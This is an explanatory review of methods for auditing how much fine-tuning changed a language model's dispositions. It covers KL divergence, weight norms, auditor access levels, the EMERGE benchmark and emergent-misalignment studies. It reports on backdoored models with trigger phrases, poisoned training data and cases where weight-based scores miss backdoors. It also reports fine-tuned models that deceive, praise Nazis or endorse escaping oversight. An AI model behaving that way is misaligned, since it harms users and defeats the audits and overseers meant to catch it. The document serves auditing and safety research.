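# Measuring how much fine-tuning changed a model's dispositions

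## Fine-tuning, and what an auditor wants to know about it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developer first trains it on an enormous collection of text. The developer or someone else then usually fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of material. Fine-tuning can give a model new skills, and it can also change how the model tends to behave, such as how often it refuses dangerous requests, how readily it flatters, or whether it inserts insecure code into a program when a particular phrase appears. People who receive a model that others have fine-tuned want to know how much it has changed. Researchers have proposed many metrics that might show this, but they measure quite different things.

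### From weights to probabilities

A model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learned in training. A small model has hundreds of millions of them, most of them in large rectangular matrices. Lists of numbers called activations represent the text so far, and each layer multiplies them by its weight matrices and passes the result on. The last layer produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The software draws the next token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

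Suppose only two tokens can start a reply, one beginning a refusal and the other a compliant answer. If the refusal token's logit is 4.6 higher, the probability of refusal is 0.99. If the gap narrows to 2.2, the probability drops to 0.90. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that gaps like this one move in the intended direction on the training examples. But the model uses the same weights for every other input, so logits also change on those inputs, sometimes far from the training domain. The extreme case is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to broad misbehavior.

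The base model is the model before the fine-tuning run in question, even if it had already been trained to follow instructions. The update is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, written ΔW for one matrix and Δθ for all parameters together. Given an input activation *a*, the fine-tuned matrix returns the base matrix's output plus ΔW·*a*. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, build their whole method on that extra term because using it requires no knowledge of the training data.

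Current recipes combine three kinds of training, according to *WildTrace* (2026). Supervised fine-tuning gives the model prompts with good answers and raises the probability of those answers. Preference optimization usually comes next and uses people's judgments about which of several answers is better. One version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate model to predict those judgments and uses its scores as a reward. Another, direct preference optimization, skips the separate model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning in general has the model write its own answers and raises the probability of those that earn a reward, for example by reaching the correct result in mathematics.

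Fine-tuning can take far less computing than the original training. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, reports that for InstructGPT, an early assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3, the supervised stage took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the preference stage 60, against 3,640 for the original training. For measuring how much a model's dispositions changed, the source of the training answers matters more than the amount of computing. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal point out in *RL's Razor* (2025) that supervised fine-tuning pulls a model toward answers from outside, while reinforcement learning reweights answers the model was already giving. Two models can therefore reach the same score on a new task and end up at very different distances from their base model.

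Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, can carry out any of these methods while training far fewer parameters. The base weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, which give the update ΔW = (α/r)·*BA*, where *r* is the rank and α a scaling factor. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million entries, but with *r* = 8, *B* and *A* together have only 65,536. Many different pairs of *B* and *A* give the same product, so a measure should use the product rather than the separate factors. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this point in its appendix.

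### Size, content and harm

The question "How much did fine-tuning change the model?" combines three questions: how large the change is, what the fine-tuned model now does that the base model did not, and whether the change is harmful. A single number can answer the first.

A long fine-tuning update indicates a lot of training and little else, so its size is a poor guide to harm. Bao and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters toward one of three goals: complying with harmful requests, refusing them, or doing ordinary useful work. They measured the overall length of the update at intervals from 10 to 200 training steps and found that it grew substantially in all three cases.

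Even a correct account of what fine-tuning changed can leave open whether the change is harmful. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned a small model to write code that sends its web requests to a different host whenever a secret phrase appears in the prompt. Such a hidden, triggered behavior is called a backdoor. Another language model then read a one-page summary of the weight change and a brief describing the update's intended purpose, and flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models. When Bulut rewrote the brief to allow the redirect, the reading model flagged only 1 of the 47, although their weights were the same. A company moving its code to a new internal domain might well order such a redirect, so no formula applied to the weights alone could have shown whether this one was an attack.

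Size has its own ambiguity, since one can measure it in the weights or in the outputs. For outputs the standard measure is KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. In the "forward" direction the average runs over the base model's outputs:

KL(base ‖ fine-tuned) = Σ P_base(y) · ln [ P_base(y) / P_fine-tuned(y) ]

Suppose the base model refuses a prompt with probability 0.99, the fine-tuned model refuses it with probability 0.90, and all other replies count as compliance. Averaged over the base model's outputs, the KL divergence is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.90) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.10), or 0.094 − 0.023, which is about 0.071 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 0.10 bits. Averaging over the fine-tuned model's outputs instead gives 0.144 nats, so a reported KL means little without its direction. KL is zero only when the two distributions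 are identical.

In this example, compliance with a dangerous request became ten times as likely, but the figure 0.071 doesn't show that. A drop in how often a model chooses British spelling, from 99% of the time to 90%, would also give 0.071.

### What the auditor holds

An auditor's access determines which of these questions they can attempt. Access is usually described as white-box, grey-box or black-box, but papers define grey-box differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes log-probabilities and some activations in grey-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to logs, prompts and configuration files, without the weights. It is more practical to ask which models' weights the auditor has.

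| The auditor holds | Measures available | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Base and fine-tuned weights | Distance and rank of the update; distance weighted by Fisher information (how strongly each weight affects the outputs); KL on any prompts; description length; comparison of internals and outputs | Anything already wrong with the base model, which cancels in the subtraction |
| Fine-tuned weights only | Behavioral tests; searches for triggers; inspection of one model's internals | Every measure that needs a difference, until the base turns up |
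| Queries that return log-probabilities | Tests for whether the model changed; estimates of KL, if the base model can answer the same prompts | Update, rank, internals |
| Queries that return text only | Rates of particular behaviors; comparison of sampled answers | As above, and exact probabilities |

Bulut's setting is the easy one for an auditor. A team has a base model it trusts, a supplier sends back a fine-tuned version, and the team has enough computing power to fine-tune the base itself and see what an ordinary update looks like.

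Auditing is much harder without the base model. Zhong and Raghunathan normally extract the main directions of ΔW and flag inputs that activate them unusually strongly. When they applied the same procedure to the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses roughly 800 purpose-built backdoored models to study an auditor who knows which behavior to worry about but has no clean model for comparison. Three gradient-guided search methods never recovered a planted trigger. Testing about 24,000 candidate strings one by one did recover it wherever the backdoor worked, but the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates, which an auditor in the field could not count on.

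An auditor can often identify a model's base even when it is undocumented. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, document no parent. Its tool compares a sample of a model's weights with those of known bases, and it picked the right parent for all 13 derived models in the paper's test. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) shows that such evidence reflects ancestry rather than resemblance, since its score cleanly separated real descendants from models that had only learned to imitate the original's outputs. Closely related bases are still hard to tell apart. The *modelDNA* tool reports a tie when a model matches both Mistral 7B v0.1 and v0.3, and an auditor who then subtracts the wrong base's weights will count the difference between the two bases as part of the fine-tuning update.

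Outside evaluators can usually only query a model; *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access typical of current third-party work. Many customers are limited in the same way, since a company that outsources fine-tuning can often use the resulting model only through the vendor's interface, as Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues note in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026). What an auditor can measure then depends largely on whether the interface returns log-probabilities. If it returns them for text the auditor supplies, the auditor can sample answers from the base model, score them with both models, and average the differences in log-probability to estimate forward KL.

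Many interfaces return less than that. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter gave log-probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These were still enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning with the prompt "x", and hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year. The test is for any kind of change, so new hardware or a new system prompt can also trigger it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses only sampled replies to test whether the parameters have changed, not by how much.

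Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access allows more confident evaluations. It surely can, but it does so less reliably in practice. In *AuditBench* (2026), where an AI agent searched for behaviors planted in test models, the best tools worked through prompts and answers and beat those that read activations. Bulut's reviewer did better with a comparison of the two models' token probabilities on six example tasks, which took little compute, than with the summary of the weights. It flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models using the comparison and 40 using the summary. On LoRA adapters, it flagged 41 of 48 using the comparison and none using the summary.

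### How to judge a measure

R², one of three statistics that recur in the evidence, is the share of the variation in one quantity that is explained by a line or curve relating it to another. It is 1 if every point lies on the curve and 0 if the curve does no better than guessing the average. Shenfeld and colleagues plotted models' decline in old skills against their forward KL on the new task, and got an R² of 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.71 for language models.

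Spearman correlation measures how closely two quantities agree in how they rank the same cases. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, however uneven the steps between cases, and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Bao and colleagues mixed harmful and benign training examples in 19 proportions, and a score they computed from each update had a Spearman correlation of 0.986 to 0.992 with the harmful share.

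AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups. It is the chance that the score ranks a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. It does not set a threshold, and the number of false alarms depends on the threshold. Bulut's reviewer flagged 85% of the backdoored models and 2.2% of the clean ones. If one update in a thousand had a backdoor, those rates would produce about 26 false alarms for every backdoor caught.

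An auditor can judge any proposed measure by whether it rises when behavior changes more, separates harmful from harmless runs of equal size, detects rare behavior, and gives values that can be compared across models and training methods.

A measure of how much fine-tuning changed a model may not rise with the change in its behavior. Shenfeld and colleagues found large weight changes without forgetting, and forgetting after small ones, although forgetting is a loss of ability rather than a change in disposition. Bao and colleagues tested something closer to disposition by comparing their score with the success rate of attacks meant to draw out harmful answers. They found Spearman correlations between 0.716 and 0.931, depending on the model. The score tracked attack success much less closely than it tracked the training mixture.

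Testing for harm among updates of equal size requires matched controls, which are fine-tunes made with the same recipe and prompts but without the content under test. Bao and colleagues built pairs of runs with identical prompts, example order, random seed and settings, and changed only whether the answers to harmful prompts complied or refused. The length of the update distinguished complying runs from refusing ones with an AUROC of 0.74. Their score, which compares an update with reference fine-tunes of known purpose, reached 0.99.

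An average over prompts can hide a large change in rare behavior. Suppose a trigger cuts the probability of refusal from 0.99 to 0.01. On prompts that contain it, forward KL is about 4.5 nats. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger and nothing else has changed, the average is 0.00045 nats, less than a hundredth of the mild shift worked out above. Comparing weights avoids this dilution but doesn't guarantee detection either. On backdoored models, Bao and colleagues' score fell to an AUROC of 0.23, worse than guessing, and recovered only to 0.72 after they added backdoored examples to the references.

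Published measures leave comparability unaddressed more often than any other requirement. Bao and colleagues compute AUROC separately for each model because they do not assume that scores from different models share a scale. In three of their four models, the direction that separates harmful from harmless updates under LoRA was almost perpendicular to the one under full fine-tuning. Sometimes measurements differ only because of the number format. Earlier work had reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small fraction of the weights, and Shenfeld and colleagues traced this effect in their own runs to bfloat16, a compact format that rounds away very small changes. When they repeated the training in the more precise float32, the models performed identically, but the changes were no longer confined to a small fraction of the weights.

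## What counts as a change of disposition

A disposition is a pattern of conditional response: in situations of a certain kind, the model tends to respond in a certain way. Measuring one takes a set of prompts to represent the situation, a rule for sorting responses into kinds, and enough samples to estimate how often each kind occurs. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, wrote this down for opinions. For a topic *T*, such as immigration, and a stance *s*, which can be support, neutral or oppose, they define the model's value as the average probability of each stance:

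v(T, s) = E[ p(s | x, y, T) ]

The average is over prompts *x* on the topic and responses *y* that the model samples. The same formula works for other dispositions. For example, it gives the model's tendency to refuse if the topic is dangerous requests and "refuses" and "complies" replace the stances. A change of disposition is the fine-tuned model's list of averages minus the base model's. If refusals fall from 0.99 to 0.90, the change is −0.09 in refusing and +0.09 in complying.

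A single output is poor evidence of a disposition, because models sample their replies. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 1% of the time, ten samples will include no harmful answers about 90% of the time.

A capability is what the model is able to do, whether or not it tends to do it. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, changed models' dispositions with almost no change in their capabilities. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B to answer ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance in the voice of an evil character. The models became malicious on unrelated prompts, while their accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, hardly changed. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice instead lowered MMLU accuracy and left explicit malice near zero.

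What a model says about its values when asked is also a disposition, but a narrow one. The EMERGE benchmark, described below, tests for anti-human sentiment by asking the model to agree or disagree with 402 attitude statements, such as statements about escaping human oversight. A shift on this benchmark means that the model endorses such views more often. A tendency to evade oversight while running software on someone's behalf is a separate disposition, and measuring it takes different prompts.

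Researchers also infer values from choices. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They divided the number of a model's answers matching one group's majority by the number matching either group's, so 0.5 means no lean and 0.8 means four matches with one group for every match with the other. They observed a tendency to pick certain options in a multiple-choice format. Calling it a value preference assumes that the tendency carries over to other formats. Their results give some reason for caution, because models that answered directly leaned further than their training data, while in a setting where they reasoned first, the lean stayed close to the proportions in the data.

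### Three cases that test the definition

Suppose a model used to name Canberra as Australia's capital but now says Sydney because fine-tuning erased the fact. A definition based only on the pattern of response counts this as a change of disposition, which seems wrong. The definition needs to count a changed response only if the model could still have given the old one.

Checking that condition means measuring ability alongside behavior. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) complain in *Position* that many studies of misalignment do this only narrowly. The EMERGE team uses three tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, flag a fine-tune as doubtful if its ability score falls by more than five percentage points while misalignment rises. Across their fine-tunes, the change in ability correlated only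 weakly with the change in behavior, at −0.27 for hallucination and −0.04 for discrimination. Lost skill therefore explains a little of the apparent rise in hallucination and almost none of the rise in discrimination.

A model that refuses more requests of every kind has changed its disposition, but the change can look like an improvement on a harm score. Suppose the base model gives 100 coherent answers, 20 of them bad, and the fine-tuned model refuses half of all requests regardless of content. The fine-tuned model then gives 10 bad answers, 40 good answers and 50 refusals. Its rate of bad answers has halved to 10% of all responses, but is still 20% if refusals are excluded.

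Domingues and colleagues use both denominators. For requests that a model should decline, such as instructions for a weapon, they keep refusals in the count, since refusing is the right response. For questions with a correct answer, they leave refusals out and report the change in the refusal rate separately. Researchers can tell whether a model has become more careful or merely less useful only by testing it on harmless questions.

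The hardest case is a model that misbehaves only when the prompt contains a trigger. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when the trip was a fishing trip. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, matched the original model's.

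Under a conditional definition, the cue is part of the situation, so the disposition toward road trips stayed the same and the one toward fishing trips changed. Su and colleagues instead describe a lasting "character" inside the model and a "persona" that inputs can switch on. To create such a switch, they trained models on 500 harmful examples that began with a trigger and 500 benign ones that did not. The models then showed the harmful trait strongly with the trigger and at close to the usual level without it. Under either description, a clean evaluation covers only the kinds of situation that its prompts represent.

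### Emergent misalignment and the EMERGE benchmark

The fish recipes are a variant of a better-known experiment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. As Dubiński and colleagues recount, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, has become the standard example of narrow training with broad effects. Other groups have since produced it by training on bad financial advice, examples of cheating on harmless tasks, and even unpopular aesthetic preferences.

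Emergent misalignment is a useful test for any measure of change because the training domain is known and the important changes lie outside it. Most studies have measured it as Betley's group did. They ask the model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and have another language model grade each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and report the result as a single percentage.

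Domingues and colleagues built EMERGE to replace that percentage with a profile of eight behaviors. It has 3,202 test items from established benchmarks, roughly 400 for each behavior: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. The team fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, producing 104 fine-tuned models. All used LoRA with the same settings, one pass through the data and one random seed. The team sampled ten responses to each open-ended prompt, and two language models from different companies graded them against a separate rubric for each behavior.

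The team also trained matched controls to isolate the effect of the bad answers. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the control used identical prompts with good answers in place of bad ones. The exception was insecure code, whose control shares under 5% of its prompts.

The team also removed test items that resembled the training data. GPT-5 sorted every item into one of 15 subject categories, including a catch-all "other", and people reviewed the labels. If even one training example fell into a named subject, the team removed all test items on that subject for that dataset. For example, this left 49 weapons items for a model trained on wrong science answers. The team required at least 100, so it did not score the model on that behavior. It also excluded hallucination for the dataset that trains models to hallucinate, and sycophancy for the one that trains them to flatter.

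The score for each behavior *b* is a headroom-normalized shift, meaning the rise in its rate *r* as a share of the rise that was still possible:

Δ_b = (r_b,fine-tuned − r_b,base) / (1 − r_b,base)

A rate that rises from 0 to 0.40 gives a shift of 0.40, and so does a rate that rises from 0.70 to 0.82. Zero means no change, 1 means the worst possible rate, and a negative shift means the behavior became rarer. The normalization matters most for deception, where the test items pressure a model to deny something it knows or has been told, because the base models already did so 40% to 70% of the time. Gemma-4-31B has a deception shift of 0.425, although its rate rose by only about 12 percentage points.

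The table gives average shifts over the 13 datasets for five of the behaviors and for all eight combined. The last two columns show changes in ability and in the share of coherent answers, in percentage points.

| Model | All eight | Deception | Hallucination | Discrimination | Sycophancy | CBRN | Ability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.730 | 0.698 | 0.438 | 0.176 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
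| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.406 | 0.333 | 0.127 | 0.080 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.320 | 0.245 | 0.223 | 0.036 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.200 | 0.207 | 0.116 | 0.035 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.271 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 0.024 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.262 | 0.170 | 0.173 | 0.053 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.000 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
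| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.003 | −0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The controls suggest that the bad answers caused these shifts. Their combined shift averaged −0.023, against 0.233 for the misaligned fine-tunes, and good answers made deception rarer. One exception was Ministral-3-14B, which reached 0.275 after training on secure code, where the prompts did not match. Part of its shift on insecure code may therefore come from training on any code, secure or not. It also lost nearly seven points of ability, which Domingues and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated its score.

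In the bottom row, fine-tuning changed the model's weights but not its measured behavior, which matters for anyone who hopes to read dispositions from weights. Training on Qwen3.8-27B converged and the adapters were active during testing, yet the average rate of misaligned behavior went from 13.5% to 13.7%, and none of the eight behaviors shifted. The researchers suspect the cause is the model's hybrid design, in which LoRA reached the attention matrices of only 16 of the 64 layers.

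### How solid the ground truth is

Errors in the behavioral score affect any test of a weight or output measure against behavior. Gupta and colleagues graded the same set of responses several times, changing the judge model and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Two studies could therefore report rates that differ by a factor of three even if their models were identical.

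Rankings of models seem to depend less on the choice of thresholds and judge than rates do. Domingues and colleagues recomputed their results at 15 combinations of thresholds, and the order of the eight models never changed by more than a swap between close neighbors. Their two judges also put the models in the same order.

But the two judges agreed with each other more than with a human annotator, so their agreement doesn't show that their grades are correct. On individual responses, Cohen's kappa (where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.80 between the judges but only about 0.60 between the judges and the annotator. Agreement with the annotator was lower for deception (0.44 for one judge and 0.36 for the other) and for CBRN (0.30 for both). These figures come from about 22 items per behavior and one annotator, so they are rough. Still, deception shows the largest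 shift in nine of the 13 datasets, and it is one of the behaviors the judges grade least reliably.

Results also depend on how the rule is worded. Su and colleagues counted a response as misaligned only if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or clearly unethical, and they found almost no misaligned responses after training on incorrect advice. EMERGE used a separate rubric for each behavior and mostly different models, and it shows clear shifts after training on data from the same collection.

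A low misalignment rate may not be caused by harmful training data. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two harmless but unusual datasets, one of unpopular aesthetic preferences and one of scatological answers, and 5.9% and 4.5% of coherent responses, respectively, counted as misaligned. An auditor who finds a rate of 5% would need to know what harmless but unusual training does to the same model before concluding that the data was harmful.

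Domingues and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Craig Dickson showing that the reported rate is highly sensitive to the format of the response. For example, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, its misalignment rate stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When a system prompt told the model to put its answer in a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned a model on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 benign examples. The model could still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained code-related cues.

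The Python-string result suggests that the model has learned to behave differently when a request resembles its training data, as a request for code-like output does. Dickson's finding therefore doesn't have to mean that the rates are unreliable. Under a conditional definition, both rates are correct and describe two different dispositions, so it is a mistake to report either one as "the" misalignment of the model.

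In the most skeptical study, *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues tested whether emergent misalignment survives repeated reversal. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. They used the risky answers first, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again, and also ran the opposite order, with adapters of rank 1 and rank 32. Every 25 steps, they sampled 50 answers to each of Betley's eight questions.

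The first round of training on risky advice caused misalignment, as expected. About 40 safe examples then removed nearly all of it, and the model stayed aligned through another round of risky advice. This apparent immunity was largely an artifact of answer length. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, a realigned model could become misaligned again.

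Rao and colleagues also tracked the direction in which the adapter's weights moved. At each checkpoint they compared the position five steps earlier with the position five steps later, using a cosine that is −1 if the path is straight and +1 if it doubles back. Earlier work had linked a sudden turn in this path to the onset of misalignment. Rao and colleagues found one turn, around step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with a change in behavior. In later phases the cosine had many peaks and troughs, whether the model was getting better or worse.

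The study covers one base model and mainly one dataset, and it states that its results do not mean emergent misalignment is absent. Seven of the eight models in EMERGE showed some of it. The result counts more against claims about how fast misalignment appears and how easily training removes it. Matched controls also need more than identical prompts, which do not guarantee answers of similar length.

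The studies disagree about whether emergent misalignment includes greater compliance with dangerous requests, and the question remains open. Rao and colleagues saw no strong sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests, and concluded that the effect mostly concerns harmful answers to harmless questions. In EMERGE, items from the same source shifted by 0.226 on average. The models and training data differ, so both results may be right, but it would be unwise to assume that emergent misalignment always includes or always excludes such compliance.

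### Values through successive stages of training

Most fine-tuning has no malicious content, and its effects on dispositions are less dramatic but easy to find. Bhatia and colleagues tracked these effects during training using 550 questions on 11 topics. At regular intervals, they sampled five answers to each question and had GPT-4o classify the stance of each answer. They had first checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and agreed with 92% of them. For each stance, they measured the drift magnitude, which is the change in its average probability over a training stage, and the drift time, which is the fraction of the stage that passed before the probability came close to its extreme.

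Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the change, and did so early in training. When Llama-3 with 3 billion parameters was fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 within the first 9% of training. When the same model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, that probability changed by only 0.01, but the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. In both cases the model picked up the slant of its training data, since 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Most people who chose these datasets to teach models to follow instructions probably weren't considering immigration.

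Preference optimization on two popular datasets changed stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the drift minimal, which fits the results for abortion, where no stance moved by more than 0.13, better than those for climate change, where support rose by 0.20 with one algorithm and 0.27 with another. They attribute the generally small effect to the datasets, whose preferred and rejected answers differ mainly in style and rarely in stance.

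To test this explanation, they wrote 9,453 pairs of answers with clearly opposed stances. Training toward the supportive answers with direct preference optimization now raised support for immigration by 0.53, and a simpler variant, SIMPO, raised it by 0.15. Proximal policy optimization, the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback, left it unchanged, probably because its objective penalizes KL divergence from the starting model. Weakening the penalty allowed more drift. So the same preferences can produce a large change of disposition or none, depending on the algorithm.

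Liu and colleagues controlled the mixture of opinions more tightly. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on survey answers, varying the share that matched one group's majority from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. All the models started with supervised fine-tuning, and some went on to direct preference optimization, reinforcement learning or both. Every model exaggerated the imbalance in its data on questions that the training covered, and the models leaned the same way, but less strongly, on other questions.

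A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture returned all 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B to the midpoint, whatever their initial lean. Direct preference optimization on an even mixture instead left them close to that lean.

Models with the same lean on a survey can also differ in how easily that lean can be changed, which the survey alone would not show. Liu and colleagues compared models that leaned Republican at the end of two-stage training. Some had leaned that way since the first stage, and others had been neutral after it. The researchers applied several interventions and counted how many answers flipped. An intervention labeled "override", which acts while the model is running, flipped 2% of answers in the first group and 10% in the second. Another, labeled CFT, which continues to change the weights, flipped 20% and 36%.

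### How much one number can carry

Domingues and colleagues tested whether a single number is enough by scoring all 104 fine-tunes on Betley's eight questions and comparing the resulting rate with the eight-behavior profile. The rate measured the overall size of the change well, correlating at 0.84 with the average shift, but its errors were sometimes large. Averaged over the eight models, the fine-tunes on insecure code and on one set of wrong mathematics answers both scored 0.00, although the first had shifted by 0.18 in discrimination and the second by 0.31 in deception.

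The team then compared pairs of fine-tunes whose Betley rates were within 0.05 of each other. In a typical pair, the average shifts differed by only 0.041, but the two fine-tunes were 0.28 apart on the behavior where they differed most, four times what resampling the test items would produce by chance. In 68% of the pairs, at least one behavior differed by more than 0.20, most often deception. Some of the mismatch may come from differences between the base models, because the Betley rate describes the fine-tuned model alone, while the profile measures change from the base.

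There is a good argument, though, that "how misaligned did it become?" is a sensible question with a roughly one-dimensional answer. The eight behaviors tend to rise and fall together. In a principal component analysis, which looks for the combinations of behaviors that account for most of the variation, one shared component explained 77.5% of it. The second, mostly deception, explained 9.8%, and the third, mostly CBRN, explained 4.1%.

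That figure probably makes the single number look better than it is, though. Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average profile before the analysis to see how behaviors vary together apart from differences between datasets. An auditor with an unknown checkpoint usually does not know the dataset, and the audit is meant to find, among other things, the differences that the subtraction removed.

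Any measure of dispositional change should therefore capture a set of shifts, one for each combination of situation and response that matters. A distance, a divergence or a count of bits is a single number, so it can track at most one summary of those shifts. The most promising summary is their average size, but even a measure that tracked it perfectly could give the same score to a fine-tune that made a model deceptive and one that made it discriminatory.

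## Distance between weights and rank of the update

The simplest way to quantify an update is to treat it as a list of numbers and measure its length. The L1 norm adds the absolute values of the entries. The Frobenius norm squares the entries, adds them and takes the square root, which gives ordinary straight-line distance. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the update matrix ΔW can stretch an input. For an activation *a*, the update changes the weight matrix's output by ΔW·*a*, whose length is at most the spectral norm times the length of *a*.

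The L1, Frobenius and spectral norms of the same update can differ widely. If fine-tuning changes a single entry of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix by 1, all three norms are 1. If it instead raises each of the million entries by 0.001, the Frobenius and spectral norms are still 1, but the L1 norm is 1,000. If the million small changes have random signs, the L1 and Frobenius norms stay the same, but the spectral norm falls to about 0.06 because the changes largely cancel on any input.

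Raw norms grow with the size of the model, so researchers usually report a relative change, which is the Frobenius norm of the update divided by that of the base weights. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, found relative changes between 1.2% and 12.7% in seven released pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Three models with long further training on mathematics or code had relative changes between 89% and 156%.

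Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Applied to the weights of two models, it tests whether one descends from the other. Altaf found a cosine of at least 0.99 for the seven ordinary pairs, but 0.00 between a released fine-tune of OLMo 2 1B and the main release of its supposed base model. The real parent was a checkpoint the developers had published only as a side branch. Applied to two updates, cosine similarity tests whether two training runs moved the model in the same direction.

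The last simple measure is the share of weights that changed, which is the fraction of nonzero entries in ΔW. It depends heavily on the number format, as explained below.

### Moving the weights without changing the model

None of these distances is determined by the function the model computes, because different weights can compute the same function. A ReLU unit, a standard building block, multiplies its input by an incoming weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies what is left by an outgoing weight. With both weights at 1, an input of 2 gives an output of 2. Multiplying the incoming weight by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every input. An input of 2, for example, now gives 20 × 0.1 = 2. But the weights have moved from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), a distance of √(9² + 0.9²), or about 9, which is more than six times their original length.

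A change of weights that leaves the function intact is called a reparameterization. After one, moving the same distance in weight space can change the output by a different amount. For example, raising the outgoing weight by 0.1 increases the output by 10% if the incoming and outgoing weights start at (1, 1), but doubles it if they start at (10, 0.1).

Llama and Qwen models can also be rescaled without changing their output, because their feed-forward layers contain pairs of weights where multiplying one by a constant and dividing the other by it cancels out. Ordinary fine-tuning probably does little of this, since it doesn't reduce the training loss. But someone could do it deliberately to make an update look larger than it is without affecting the model's performance.

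### Five ways to count directions

Rank describes the shape of an update rather than its length. Any matrix is a sum of pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called a singular value. The largest singular value is the spectral norm. The squared singular values add up to the squared Frobenius norm, so dividing one of them by that total gives the share of the update's "energy" in that piece.

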